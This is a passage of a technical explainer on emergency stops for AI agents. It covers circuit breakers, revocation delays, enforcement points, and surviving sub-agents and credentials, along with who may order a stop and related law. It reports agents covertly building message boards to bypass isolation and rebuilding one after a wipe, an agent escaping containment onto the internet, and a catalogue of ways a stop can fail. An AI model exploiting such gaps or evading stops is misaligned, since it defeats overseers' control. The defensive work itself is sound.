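With strict checking, the platform also has to decide what to do when it can't reach the counter. Allowing calls removes the limit until the counter recovers, while refusing them stops every agent that has a budget. For customers who need a hard limit, LiteLLM has a setting that makes its gateway reject a request if neither the counter nor the database can confirm the spending so far.

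### Other circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. A budget is one kind, and the software package documentation *brakes* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) describes several others. Each can also stop an agent that is working properly, which is called a false trip.

| What the breaker measures | Fault it catches | Healthy work it may stop |
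|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | A loop that calls tools very fast | A return with 60 items |
| Repeated actions | An agent that looks up one order again and again | Twelve look-ups for twelve different orders |
| Error rate | An agent that keeps sending malformed refund requests | Any refund agent while the payment company is down |
| Total cost | A slow retry loop | A long dispute with many messages |

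The details of a rule affect how often it trips by mistake. The repeat breaker in *brakes* counts consecutive uses of the same action by name, so it counts twelve different orders as twelve repeats. TokenOps checks whether the same action keeps producing the same result, and tries to correct the agent before stopping it.

An error-rate breaker also needs a minimum number of calls before it can trip. Suppose it trips when half of an agent's calls fail, and one call in ten fails in normal operation. If the breaker can trip after a single call, it will halt 10% of healthy runs on their first call. If it waits for ten calls, the chance of halting a healthy run at that point falls to about 0.16%, provided the failures are independent. A platform with 6,000 runs a day would still halt about ten healthy runs a day. But failures often aren't independent. When the payment company goes down, the breakers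 for all 40 shops may trip within minutes of each other, stopping refunds across the platform.

A breaker that counts attempts can refuse the call that would cross the limit, but one that measures errors or cost has to wait for the call's result, so it can stop only the next call.

False trips can also come from bad data. A customer's post on Google's developer forum, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), describes about 15 hours of refused requests while the usage page showed only ¥9,089. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 one customer with $0.19 in charges received an estimate of $2.5 billion. AWS confirmed in a statement quoted by The Stack that the false costs set off customers' budget alerts. The error could also have stopped servers that customers had told AWS to stop at a certain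 cost, though no such case is known. AWS has since changed its own alarms to halt the bill calculation immediately.

Spending from before a budget was set can count towards it. In LiteLLM, if a team member has spent $500 and an administrator then sets a $100 limit, the gateway rejects that person's next request.

Restoring service after an automatic cut-off takes time and can leave a gap in protection. After someone lifts a Google Cloud spending cap, services may need up to an hour to return to normal. The cap won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount, so a customer who lifts it after a false alarm without raising the amount has no cap on runaway spending for the rest of the month.

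### What a budget cannot measure

A model call that leads an agent to delete a customer database may cost less than a cent, so the refund run's $1 budget would allow it. A limit on calls per minute would also allow it, because one call is enough. Microsoft makes a similar point about quality, saying that a cost cap "can't tell a right answer from a wrong one".

Rules about the action itself suit such cases better. Ugbomeh recommends separating tools that read data from tools that change it, and requiring approval for payments, destructive deletions and changes to live software. Combining these risks with spending in a single score can hide them. In Ugbomeh's sample code, a run pauses when its risk score reaches 0.6, but one action that changes data adds less than 0.02. An agent could delete the shoe shop's order records on its first call without reaching the threshold, if it was permitted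 to use the deletion tool.

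## Making a stop take effect

When an operator presses "Stop refund agent", the control plane records the order, but refunds continue until the order reaches software that can refuse them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the withdrawal of an agent's permission into six stages. For the refund agent, they would be:

1. The control plane records the stop.
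2. The control plane queues a message about it.
3. A receiver near the tool gateways acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks the message and stores it.
5. Every gateway that could pass on a refund applies the block and confirms it.
6. No refund gets through those gateways during a set period of observation.

Liu and colleagues tested this path on 16 cloud servers with eight gateways. Two receivers each served four gateways, and in the faulty condition the researchers cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, so the first four stages looked normal. The disconnected gateways let through all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in total. This was about half only because the researchers had assigned half the calls to those gateways, so the result doesn't indicate how often such faults occur.

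In a further test, where an agent chose its own calls, the gateways refused all 31 calls made after a revocation had reached every gateway. When a revocation stalled at a receiver, 344 later calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or databases. A console that reports "stopped" at stage 4 could therefore be wrong, so it should wait for stage 5 and list any gateways that have not confirmed.

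### Where to refuse the action

A platform can refuse an agent's actions at several enforcement points, and each leaves something out.

| Enforcement point | What it blocks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, the program that starts runs and passes work between agents | New runs and new steps | A tool call already under way |
| Model gateway | New requests to the AI model | A payment already in a queue, and scheduled code that needs no model |
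| Tool gateway | Calls to the refund, email and other tools | Calls that the agent's program sends straight to the outside service |
| Credential issuer | New and renewed tokens | Tokens that agents already hold |
| Network | Traffic from the agents' servers to chosen addresses | Requests that the outside service has already accepted, and a copied credential on another computer |
| Outside service | Every request from the shop's account | Payments already completed, and actions on other services |

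Suppose the refund agent has approved ten refunds and placed them in a queue. A simple program sends them to the payment company one at a time, without calling the model. A block at the model gateway prevents the agent from approving more refunds, but the ten still go out. A block at the tool gateway stops them if the program sends its requests through that gateway. The payment company can refuse them either way, but if it does so by closing the shop's account, it may also block ordinary sales.

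Cancelling a run in the orchestrator is often the most obvious way to stop an agent, but it can be unreliable. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop functions of six widely used software frameworks for building agents. The tests used no AI model. Each ran a small program that logged when an action took effect.

In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread (a parallel line of execution), which kept running after the cancellation. The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, while CrewAI waits for the late action to finish and then reports a timeout.

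Approval pauses failed too. In all five frameworks that can pause a run until a person approves an action, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. An agent could email a customer to confirm a $60 refund before a manager rejects it.

With live models in control, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written the tasks to make this possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. All five frameworks have the fault, but it may rarely appear in everyday use.

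A tool gateway avoids these faults by checking each call before sending it on. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for such a check. Its gateway doesn't cover calls that a program makes outside the monitored software. The platform can close that route with a network rule that lets agents' servers reach the payment company only through the gateway.

Network and hardware controls can also work when the agent's own server can no longer be trusted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that runs each agent in a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave it.

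No enforcement point reverses an action that has already happened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies seven points in an agent's working loop where software can intercept an action, and treats clean rollback of completed actions as the hardest part to build.

### How long a stop takes

The time it takes to stop an agent has four parts: detecting the fault, deciding to stop, relaying the order and completing work in progress. Suppose the shoe shop's email agent starts sending customers a discount code that doesn't work. It hands messages to an outside email service, which sends 20 a second.

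| Part | Time | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: customers complain and someone notices | 5 minutes | 6,000 |
| Decision: the person on duty confirms the fault and presses stop | 2 minutes | 2,400 |
| Propagation: the order reaches every server | 60 seconds | 1,200 |
| Work in progress: the email service sends what it has already accepted | 20 seconds | 400 |
| Total | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 10,000 |

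A 60-second propagation delay is easy to create by accident, because many platforms store the stop as a setting that each server reads at intervals. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* gives rough figures for each step. Saving the change takes about 0.2 seconds, and copying it to regional databases takes one to three. A cache in front of those databases may serve the old value for another 30 to 60 seconds, and each server may check for changes only once a minute. The worst-case total is just over two minutes, enough time to send about 2,460 emails.

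If 20 servers share the work equally and read the setting at different moments within the same minute, they stop one after another, and about 600 more emails go out instead of the worst-case 1,200.

A platform can shorten propagation by pushing the change to its servers, which takes milliseconds to a few seconds, according to tianpan.co. With a two-second delay, 40 emails would go out during propagation, but 8,800 would still go out during the other three parts. An automatic limit of 500 emails an hour would trip within 25 seconds, without waiting for anyone to notice or decide.

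The decision can also take much longer than two minutes, for example when nobody is sure who has the authority to order a stop. After AWS's billing alarms in July 2026, hours passed before the company began to investigate.

How fast a stop has to be depends on when the next harmful action is due. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that contains faults as they spread between agents, partly on a running smart-home service. The first preventable wrong command to a lamp typically came 7.6 seconds after an alarm. The system's orders reached the busiest site within 2.3 seconds in 99% of cases, so there was usually enough time to stop the command.

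The researchers then added a four-second delay to every order. A version of the system that ignored delivery times let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs. The full version relied only on orders that could arrive in time and let no harmful actions through.

### Why revoking a credential may not end access

An agent often acts with an access token, a temporary credential signed by an identity service. A service that receives the token, such as a payment company, can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the identity service. This check is fast and works even when the identity service is down, but it can't detect whether someone has revoked the token.

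*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two ways to make a stop take effect. The payment company can check every token with a live service, which adds a network request to every transaction. Or the issuer can make tokens last about five minutes and refuse to renew them after a stop. An agent that sends 20 emails a second could then send 6,000 more after the stop if its token had the full five minutes left.

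Tokens from Microsoft's Entra service last one hour by default. Under Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, Entra notifies a service when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. The notice usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Because services that receive these notices don't rely on expiry, their tokens can last up to 28 hours. Office365ITPros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a notice failed to arrive, the token could stay usable for more than a day.

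The system first covered people's access to email, Teams and shared files. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that it can now cut off software identities' access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, just as quickly. The software has to request the feature and licensing limits apply, so a platform's staff should check whether their agents qualify before relying on it.

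Cached permissions cause a different delay. Services such as Exchange keep copies of an organisation's access policies and group memberships, and Microsoft warns that changes may take up to a day to reach those services. On Google Cloud, policy changes typically take two minutes to take effect, while group changes take several minutes and potentially hours, according to *Access change propagation*. Removing a member from a group generally takes longer than adding one. An operator on Google Cloud can therefore usually stop an agent faster by blocking it with a policy than by removing it from a group.

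A temporary credential can also keep working after the key that created it is disabled. On AWS, a program can use a permanent key to obtain credentials that last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* notes that incident responders commonly disable only the key, which leaves an attacker's session running.

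But AWS evaluates a temporary credential's permissions at every request, so a policy that denies everything will stop the credential from working before it expires. The change may take a few minutes to apply. The table shows what these delays would mean for the email agent if nothing else stopped it.

| Measure | Published delay | Further emails at 20 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: change a policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | 2,400 to 8,400 or more |
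| Microsoft: send a revocation notice | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 18,000 |
| Microsoft: let a default token expire | Up to 1 hour | Up to 72,000 |
| Microsoft: change a policy or group | Up to 1 day | Up to 1,728,000 |
| AWS: let a temporary credential expire | Up to 36 hours | Up to 2,592,000 |

Few shops have a mailing list that long, but an agent that copies or deletes records could keep going for the full period. It is therefore better to block the agent at the tool gateway first, and then revoke the credential immediately in case someone has copied it.

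AWS's "Revoke active sessions" button can block more programs than the operator intends and still fail to keep an agent stopped. AWS permissions often belong to a role, an identity that several programs can take on. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button blocks every session of the role that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Sessions that start later work normally. If the refund agent's program automatically requests a new session when the old one fails, it could be paying refunds again within a minute, unless the operator also removes its permission to use the role.

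The button also affects everyone who uses that role. If all 40 shops' agents share one role, using the button to stop the shoe shop's agent stops the other 39 as well. AWS lets administrators block a single session by its name, but only if the platform has given each session a distinct name.

Lifting a block too early can restore permissions to a session that is still active. For one kind of user account, AWS's *Revoke user access* therefore advises leaving the deny policy in place for at least 12 hours.

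### What survives a narrow stop

A run may leave work behind even after it has ended and its token no longer works. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the token and sees the program exit. But the agent has already put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. Another program then reads the message and completes the reservation.

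The refund agent could leave several kinds of work behind.

| What survives | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | A helper that the refund agent started goes on writing to a courier | Stopping every run that descends from the first |
| Scheduled job | A timer pays any outstanding refunds at midnight | Deleting the timer, or checking for a stop when it goes off |
| Queued message | Ten approved refunds wait for the payment company | Checking for a stop before each one leaves the queue |
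| Retry | A program resends a refund request that got no answer | Cancelling the retry and asking the payment company whether the first request worked |
| Shared memory | A note tells other agents that boots need not be returned | Isolating the note and stopping the agents that have read it |
| Shared credential | The warehouse agent pays refunds with the same key | Revoking the key, which also stops its legitimate users |

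Shared memory is the hardest of these to deal with, because the harmful actions may not exist yet when the operator presses stop. In the smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, a planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with one wrong entry, and the assistant carried the error forward in its memory of the conversation. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started, blocking the planner's output did not stop the assistant from sending 13 wrong commands to a lamp, the same number as when nobody intervened.

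Clearing the queues would not have helped much either. Across the smart home and seven other workflows, only one of 76 preventable harmful actions was already queued when the alarm came. Agents that had incorporated the error produced the other 75 after the alarm.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also returned after a stop. Zhan and colleagues recount that agents meant to be isolated from each other had used their legitimate credentials to turn a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files.

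### Reaching the work left behind

To stop a run's descendants, an operator needs a record of which run started which. The platform can attach the parent run's identifier to every sub-agent, timer and queued message, and follow those identifiers when someone orders a stop. The platform has to keep this record itself because an agent can't be relied on to list its own sub-agents while someone is shutting it down, as Kelly points out in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, a post for the software vendor Waxell.

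A record of which runs started which others misses agents that only read a faulty output, so Airlock also records what each agent has read. Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, in 42 runs where one agent produced faulty content. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented all further harm in 12 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but discarded all the healthy work at risk. Airlock also prevented it in all 42, and its simpler method saved 83% of that work in the median run.

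These results assume that the alarm correctly identifies the source of the fault and that every message between agents passes through the monitored system. When the system grew to 63 sites on two computers, the central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs stayed free of harm after the alarm. A large platform would have to divide the record among several servers or accept wider stops.

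Following the tree can also stop too much. If the shoe shop's agent calls a translation agent that also works for a bookshop, shutting down the translation agent would harm the bookshop. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the link through which one agent gave authority to another, so that an agent with valid authority from elsewhere keeps working.

The platform could arrange credentials in the same tree, so that every sub-agent's credential derives from the refund agent's. Revoking the refund agent's credential would then invalidate them all. For this to work, a service that receives a request has to check the whole chain, which takes longer the more levels there are.

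Another design requires the parent to prove at regular intervals that it is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes sub-agent credentials that expire soon after these proofs stop. If they expire after 30 seconds, even a sub-agent that nobody knows about can act for at most 30 seconds after the proofs stop. However, a brief network fault at the parent can also stop healthy sub-agents.

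Zhu and Wang use a numbering system that also blocks work triggered by timers and queued messages. Suppose all the shoe shop's refund work carries the number 7. A stop raises the current number to 8, and each service that can act on a refund starts refusing work numbered 7. A timer that goes off at midnight still carries its old number, so its refund fails. Once the fault is fixed, new refunds can run under number 8 without reviving the old ones.

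In small tests without real outside providers, a scheduled action still took effect when the researchers only cancelled the task or only changed the number. The action failed when the receiving service also checked the number.

The simplest remedy is a stop flag, a stored value that software checks before every action to see whether a stop is in force. Khan built this kind of check as a gate outside the agent frameworks. Provided that all actions passed through it, the gate blocked every failure found in the earlier tests and added about one millisecond to each change.

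The check has to come immediately before the action. If a program reads the flag and then spends ten seconds preparing a refund, a stop ordered in those ten seconds won't prevent the refund. Airlock's gateway prevents this with a lock that keeps it from committing an action and applying a stop at the same time.

The flag also has to cover approval requests that people have not yet answered. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) defines a stop to include withdrawing these requests. Otherwise, a manager clearing a backlog the next morning could approve a refund from a run that an operator stopped the night before. The paper also describes a bug in which the model receives the message "denied, do not retry" when a stop closes a request. After a restart, the refund agent might then reject a customer's claim that nobody had examined.

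### When the stop flag is unreadable

If a server can't read the flag, the platform must either allow actions (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed), the same choice it faces when a budget counter is unreachable. Older industries often chose to refuse. Perez cites the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which required a driver who heard a warning charge explode on the track to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. In many process plants, equipment moves towards a safe state when it loses power or signal.

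Refusing to let agents act whenever the stop flag is unreadable, known as failing closed, can interrupt a lot of work. If the flag is readable 99.9% of the time, it is unreadable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A platform that fails closed would stop all 40 shops' agents during that time, so a fault in the stop system would itself cause a global stop. Liu and colleagues count such lost service against a revocation method, because otherwise a method that blocks everyone would look perfect.

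A platform that fails open would keep serving customers, but nobody could stop its agents during those 43 minutes. An incident is more likely than usual at such times, because the network failure that makes the flag unreachable can also cause an incident, and an intruder may block access to the flag on purpose.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) considers a middle course for software that restarts programs from an out-of-date record. The software restarts every program except those in the class that a stop might cover. The refund platform could divide its agents' actions similarly, letting them look up orders without the flag but making them wait to pay refunds. Fraud checks should continue, since stopping them would make other losses more likely.

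A time limit on the last known value helps with short interruptions. If a server that has read "run" may keep acting for 30 seconds before it has to read the flag again, a ten-second network fault usually won't interrupt it. But a stop ordered during a longer fault may take up to 30 seconds to work, enough time to send 600 emails at 20 a second. A server that has read "stop" should stay stopped until it reads a new order to run, however long that takes.

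The operator's console needs to show this uncertainty. Zhu and Wang's system reports one of three results: the old authority can cause no further actions, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. A timeout never counts as success. If the console can't confirm that a gateway has blocked refunds, the operator should treat the agent as still running and try another enforcement point, for example by asking the payment company to refuse the shop's refunds.

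## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

Asking the payment company to refuse a shop's refunds affects that shop's customers within minutes, so the platform should decide in advance who may ask. The table gives one workable division of authority. The on-call engineer is the person on duty to deal with faults. The incident lead is a named person who takes charge of a serious incident and has a deputy on every shift.

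| Person | May stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user, such as a clerk at the shoe shop | Their own runs | The clerk often sees a wrong result first, and a mistaken stop affects one task |
| The shop's administrator | Any agent, workflow or workspace in the shop, or the whole tenant | The shop bears the loss, and a mistaken stop affects no other shop |
| On-call engineer | One agent, tool or model across all tenants | The platform's staff can see that several shops share a fault |
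| Incident lead | The whole platform | Someone has to weigh the harm to all 40 shops |

The platform's staff also need the narrower stops, for example when an intruder has taken over the administrator's account.

The administrator's power matters most when the platform's staff are not yet convinced that anything is wrong. Aviation regulators are similarly independent. Perez recounts that after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the European regulator on March 12 and the US regulator on March 13, before anyone had established the cause. China did not have to persuade the Americans first, and a mistaken order would have grounded only Chinese airlines' planes.

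Shoppers may notice a fault before any of these people, but they cannot stop the agent. Perez finds that AI laws generally give bystanders no part in a stop, whereas anyone on an escalator may press its stop button. The platform can at least give shoppers a way to report a fault to the on-call engineer. The shop's ordinary customer-service address would not be suitable, because the faulty agent may be reading the messages.

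### Many people or few

Anyone may press an escalator's emergency stop button because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. Neither is true of a platform-wide halt, so the case for letting anyone order one is weaker.

Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose 200 employees can halt the platform, and each does so by mistake once in 50 years on average. That makes four mistaken halts a year, which cost the shops $120,000 at $30,000 each. Restricting the power to five people cuts the expected cost of mistakes to $3,000 a year. But suppose it takes 20 minutes longer to reach one of the five, and there are two real emergencies a year in which the agents pay out $600 a minute in wrong refunds. The delays then add $24,000, for a total of $27,000 a year.

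With these numbers, narrow authority is much cheaper. Wide authority is better once real emergencies cost more than about $2,900 a minute. It can also be better for small stops. If mistakenly stopping one shop's refund agent costs $100, four such mistakes a year cost $400, while two 20-minute delays at $15 a minute cost $600.

The calculation leaves out malice. An employee with a grudge could halt the platform to hurt the company, and a thief could stop the fraud checks before starting to steal. If 200 accounts can order a stop, a thief needs to take over only one of them.

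A platform can get some of the speed of letting anyone order a stop without giving everyone that power permanently. The on-call engineer could be allowed to halt the platform if neither the incident lead nor the deputy answers within five minutes. Or the engineer's halt could take effect at once, with a second person reviewing it within ten minutes. If nobody reviews it in time, the halt should stay in force, because an automatic expiry would restart agents that nobody had checked. Fewer people should be able to lift a stop than to order one.

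### When the automatic stop fails

Software should order the stop in some incidents, and people in others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental losses of control, such as agents that trigger escalating requests from each other, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Accidental incidents call for automatic circuit breakers, because breaking the connection between the systems ends the problem. An adversarial system adapts, so authorized people should escalate in planned steps and keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

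Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and does not cover how incidents are detected. Staff on the refund platform may not know at first whether an incident is that serious, but a narrow automatic stop is a reasonable first response either way. A person can then decide whether to widen it.

That person also has to check that the automatic stop worked. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's timeline. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with an outside service, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours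 after the alert.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an internal research model rather than a deployed agent, so the case offers little evidence about the pressure on someone whose stop would cut off paying customers. But the same sequence of events could easily happen on a commercial platform. About 147 of the roughly 162 minutes between the first contact and the manual stop came after a person had acknowledged the alert, and instant detection would have saved only 12 minutes.

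A platform can shorten that gap by giving whoever acknowledges an alert the power to stop the affected run and a deadline for doing so. For instance, if the automatic stop has not taken effect within two minutes, the engineer stops the run by hand. An engineer who is unsure whether the run is harmful should stop it anyway, since interrupting one run usually does little harm. That rule would be too blunt for stopping the whole platform, so in that case the engineer should call the incident lead and use the narrower stops in the meantime.

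### Proving who sent the order

The agent that deleted its files and shut itself down for a stranger had treated a display name as proof of identity, but anyone can type another person's name into a profile. An account number is harder to fake because the chat service assigns it and users can't edit it. An agent that accepts a false order to stop may also accept a false message that the emergency is over, which could be worse.

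Authentication, the checking of a sender's identity, therefore belongs in ordinary software outside the model. For the refund platform, it could work as follows.

1. The engineer signs in to the console with a password and a second proof, such as a hardware key.
2. The control plane looks up the engineer's account and checks whether that account may stop the chosen scope.
3. The control plane writes an order that states the scope, the time and a serial number, and adds a cryptographic signature.
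4. Each gateway checks the signature before acting on the order. It also checks the serial number, so that nobody can record an old order and send it again.
5. A log that the agents can't edit records who gave the order and why.

The second step is separate from the first, because the shoe shop's administrator may be who she claims to be and still have no right to stop the bookshop's agents. The fourth step protects stops as well as starts. Without it, an intruder could undo today's stop by resending last week's order to resume.

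A shopper who types "stop" into a chat can't go through all this, so the program can accept the open chat session as enough authority to end that shopper's own run. The message should not stop anything else.

Strict checks also slow down honest people, so engineers on duty should already be signed in. A sign-in service that is down or controlled by the intruder is a worse problem. The platform needs an emergency route that does not depend on that service, such as a sealed hardware key for the incident lead, with an alarm to senior staff whenever anyone uses it. If the platform's staff stopped a tenant because someone stole its administrator's account, that account must not be able to lift the stop.

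### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents using instructions that Perez had fixed beforehand, and Perez settled their disagreements by a set procedure. Excluding cases in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213 incidents. In 972 of these, about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

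The other 241 incidents involved a stop. The decision came from the company itself in 76 of these, a government agency in 58, a court in 41, and a platform or cloud provider in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, account for only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classifies 506 as lacking the legal or institutional authority to order one and 126 as lacking the technology. For agents, missing technology is more common than missing authority.

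| Type of system | Incidents | Share with a stop | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

However, most of these agents were physical machines. The 30 cases of missing technology include 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents, too few to show what usually goes wrong on a platform like the refund platform.

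The 80% figure has limits too. The database collects incidents in which something went wrong, so it is less likely to include stops that prevented harm, and the true share of failures to stop may be lower. The coding also involved difficult judgements. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so their agreement did not guarantee that the coding was right.

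The finding about missing authority is the least certain. The coding rules classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap because the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Someone who thinks the main thing missing is reliable filters would count many of those cases as technology gaps.

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies that govern AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's apply to a system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or its use. California's, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

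Under Korea's law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it hasn't built.

The count of seven depends on what Perez included. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, and some of the seven were not yet in force. The survey also leaves out older rules for industries that have since adopted AI, such as vehicle codes, so a company's duty to stop an agent may come from a law that does not mention AI.

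### The EU AI Act

Two provisions of the AI Act deal with stopping a high-risk system, a category that includes AI for screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Article 14(4)(e) requires the developer to let the person overseeing the system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), an organisation that has reason to think the system it uses may present a risk, even when used according to the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities.

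Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. An agent that only handles refunds for boots would probably never be high-risk.

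Suppose instead that 40 employers use one platform's agent to screen job applicants, and one of them notices that it rejects everyone over 50. Article 26(5) requires that employer to suspend its own use, much like a tenant stop. The other 39 can carry on until they notice the problem, or until the developer or an authority acts. Perez points out that the first employer has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere, even though it knows about the problem.

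Article 14(4)(e) does not specify how much the stop button must halt. The "system" could mean one employer's copy of the agent or the design that all 40 employers share, and the article does not require separate buttons for a run, a tool and a tenant. The Act also does not define a safe state. A developer that offered only a global stop might therefore meet the wording, though an overseer would hesitate to halt every employer's agent over one doubtful application.

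The Act's rules on who decides to stop a system are also weak. The employer judges for itself whether it has reason to suspend the system, using the developer's instructions. Public authorities can order a system off the market, but Perez notes that none has the power to use the built-in stop. The Act sets out who must notify whom but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

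### The US kill switch bill

The United States has no law designed for stopping AI systems in operation, which is why the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on July 23, would create one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

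The bill applies to any company that offers an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or "use pattern".

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures if it was "proportionate" to the incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model and its activity records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this itself, a check that the AI Act lacks.

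The bill covers scope in more detail than the AI Act does, but it has no rule for choosing between the measures and doesn't define a use pattern. Suspending a single account can also affect many businesses. If the refund platform buys access to a model under one account, an order to suspend that account would stop the agents of all 40 shops, even if only the shoe shop's agent had caused the trouble. The platform would probably earn too little to fall under the bill, so the order would go to the model company. The bill requires that company to notify affected operators and users where practicable, but not to give them time to prepare.

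Courts might decide what "proportionate" means. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted all deepwater drilling for six months. Perez describes how a federal court blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court held that the ruling had covered only the first. An AI company facing a global stop could make an argument similar to the one that blocked the first order.

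Orders under the bill may also come slowly in an emergency. The Secretary could issue them only after determining that an incident had occurred, and companies would have 15 days to report one. Incidents during structured testing wouldn't count. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack on Hugging Face, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

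American politicians also disagree about who should control emergency stops. Stan reports that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control with the companies, and that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and to check regularly that it works. Companies know their systems and can act quickly, but they lose money when they stop them. A government department doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it would rely heavily on what the company told it.

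### A rule from financial trading

EU law regulates stops at several levels in algorithmic trading, where software places orders on financial markets. Since January 2018, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets they are connected to. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. Article 2 requires a firm's compliance staff to have either direct use of the kill function or constant contact with someone who has it.

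An AI agent that places trades for such a firm falls under the same rule as older trading software. The article is also a useful model for other platforms, because it requires the records needed for a narrow stop. A refund platform that followed it could cancel one shop's queued refunds or every shop's, and its records would show which agent had approved each refund.

The article does not specify when a firm should cancel one client's orders and when it should cancel all orders. It covers only orders still waiting to be executed, so completed trades stand. An algorithm that keeps running after its orders are cancelled may place new ones, so the firm has to stop the algorithm as well.

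## How stopping every agent does harm

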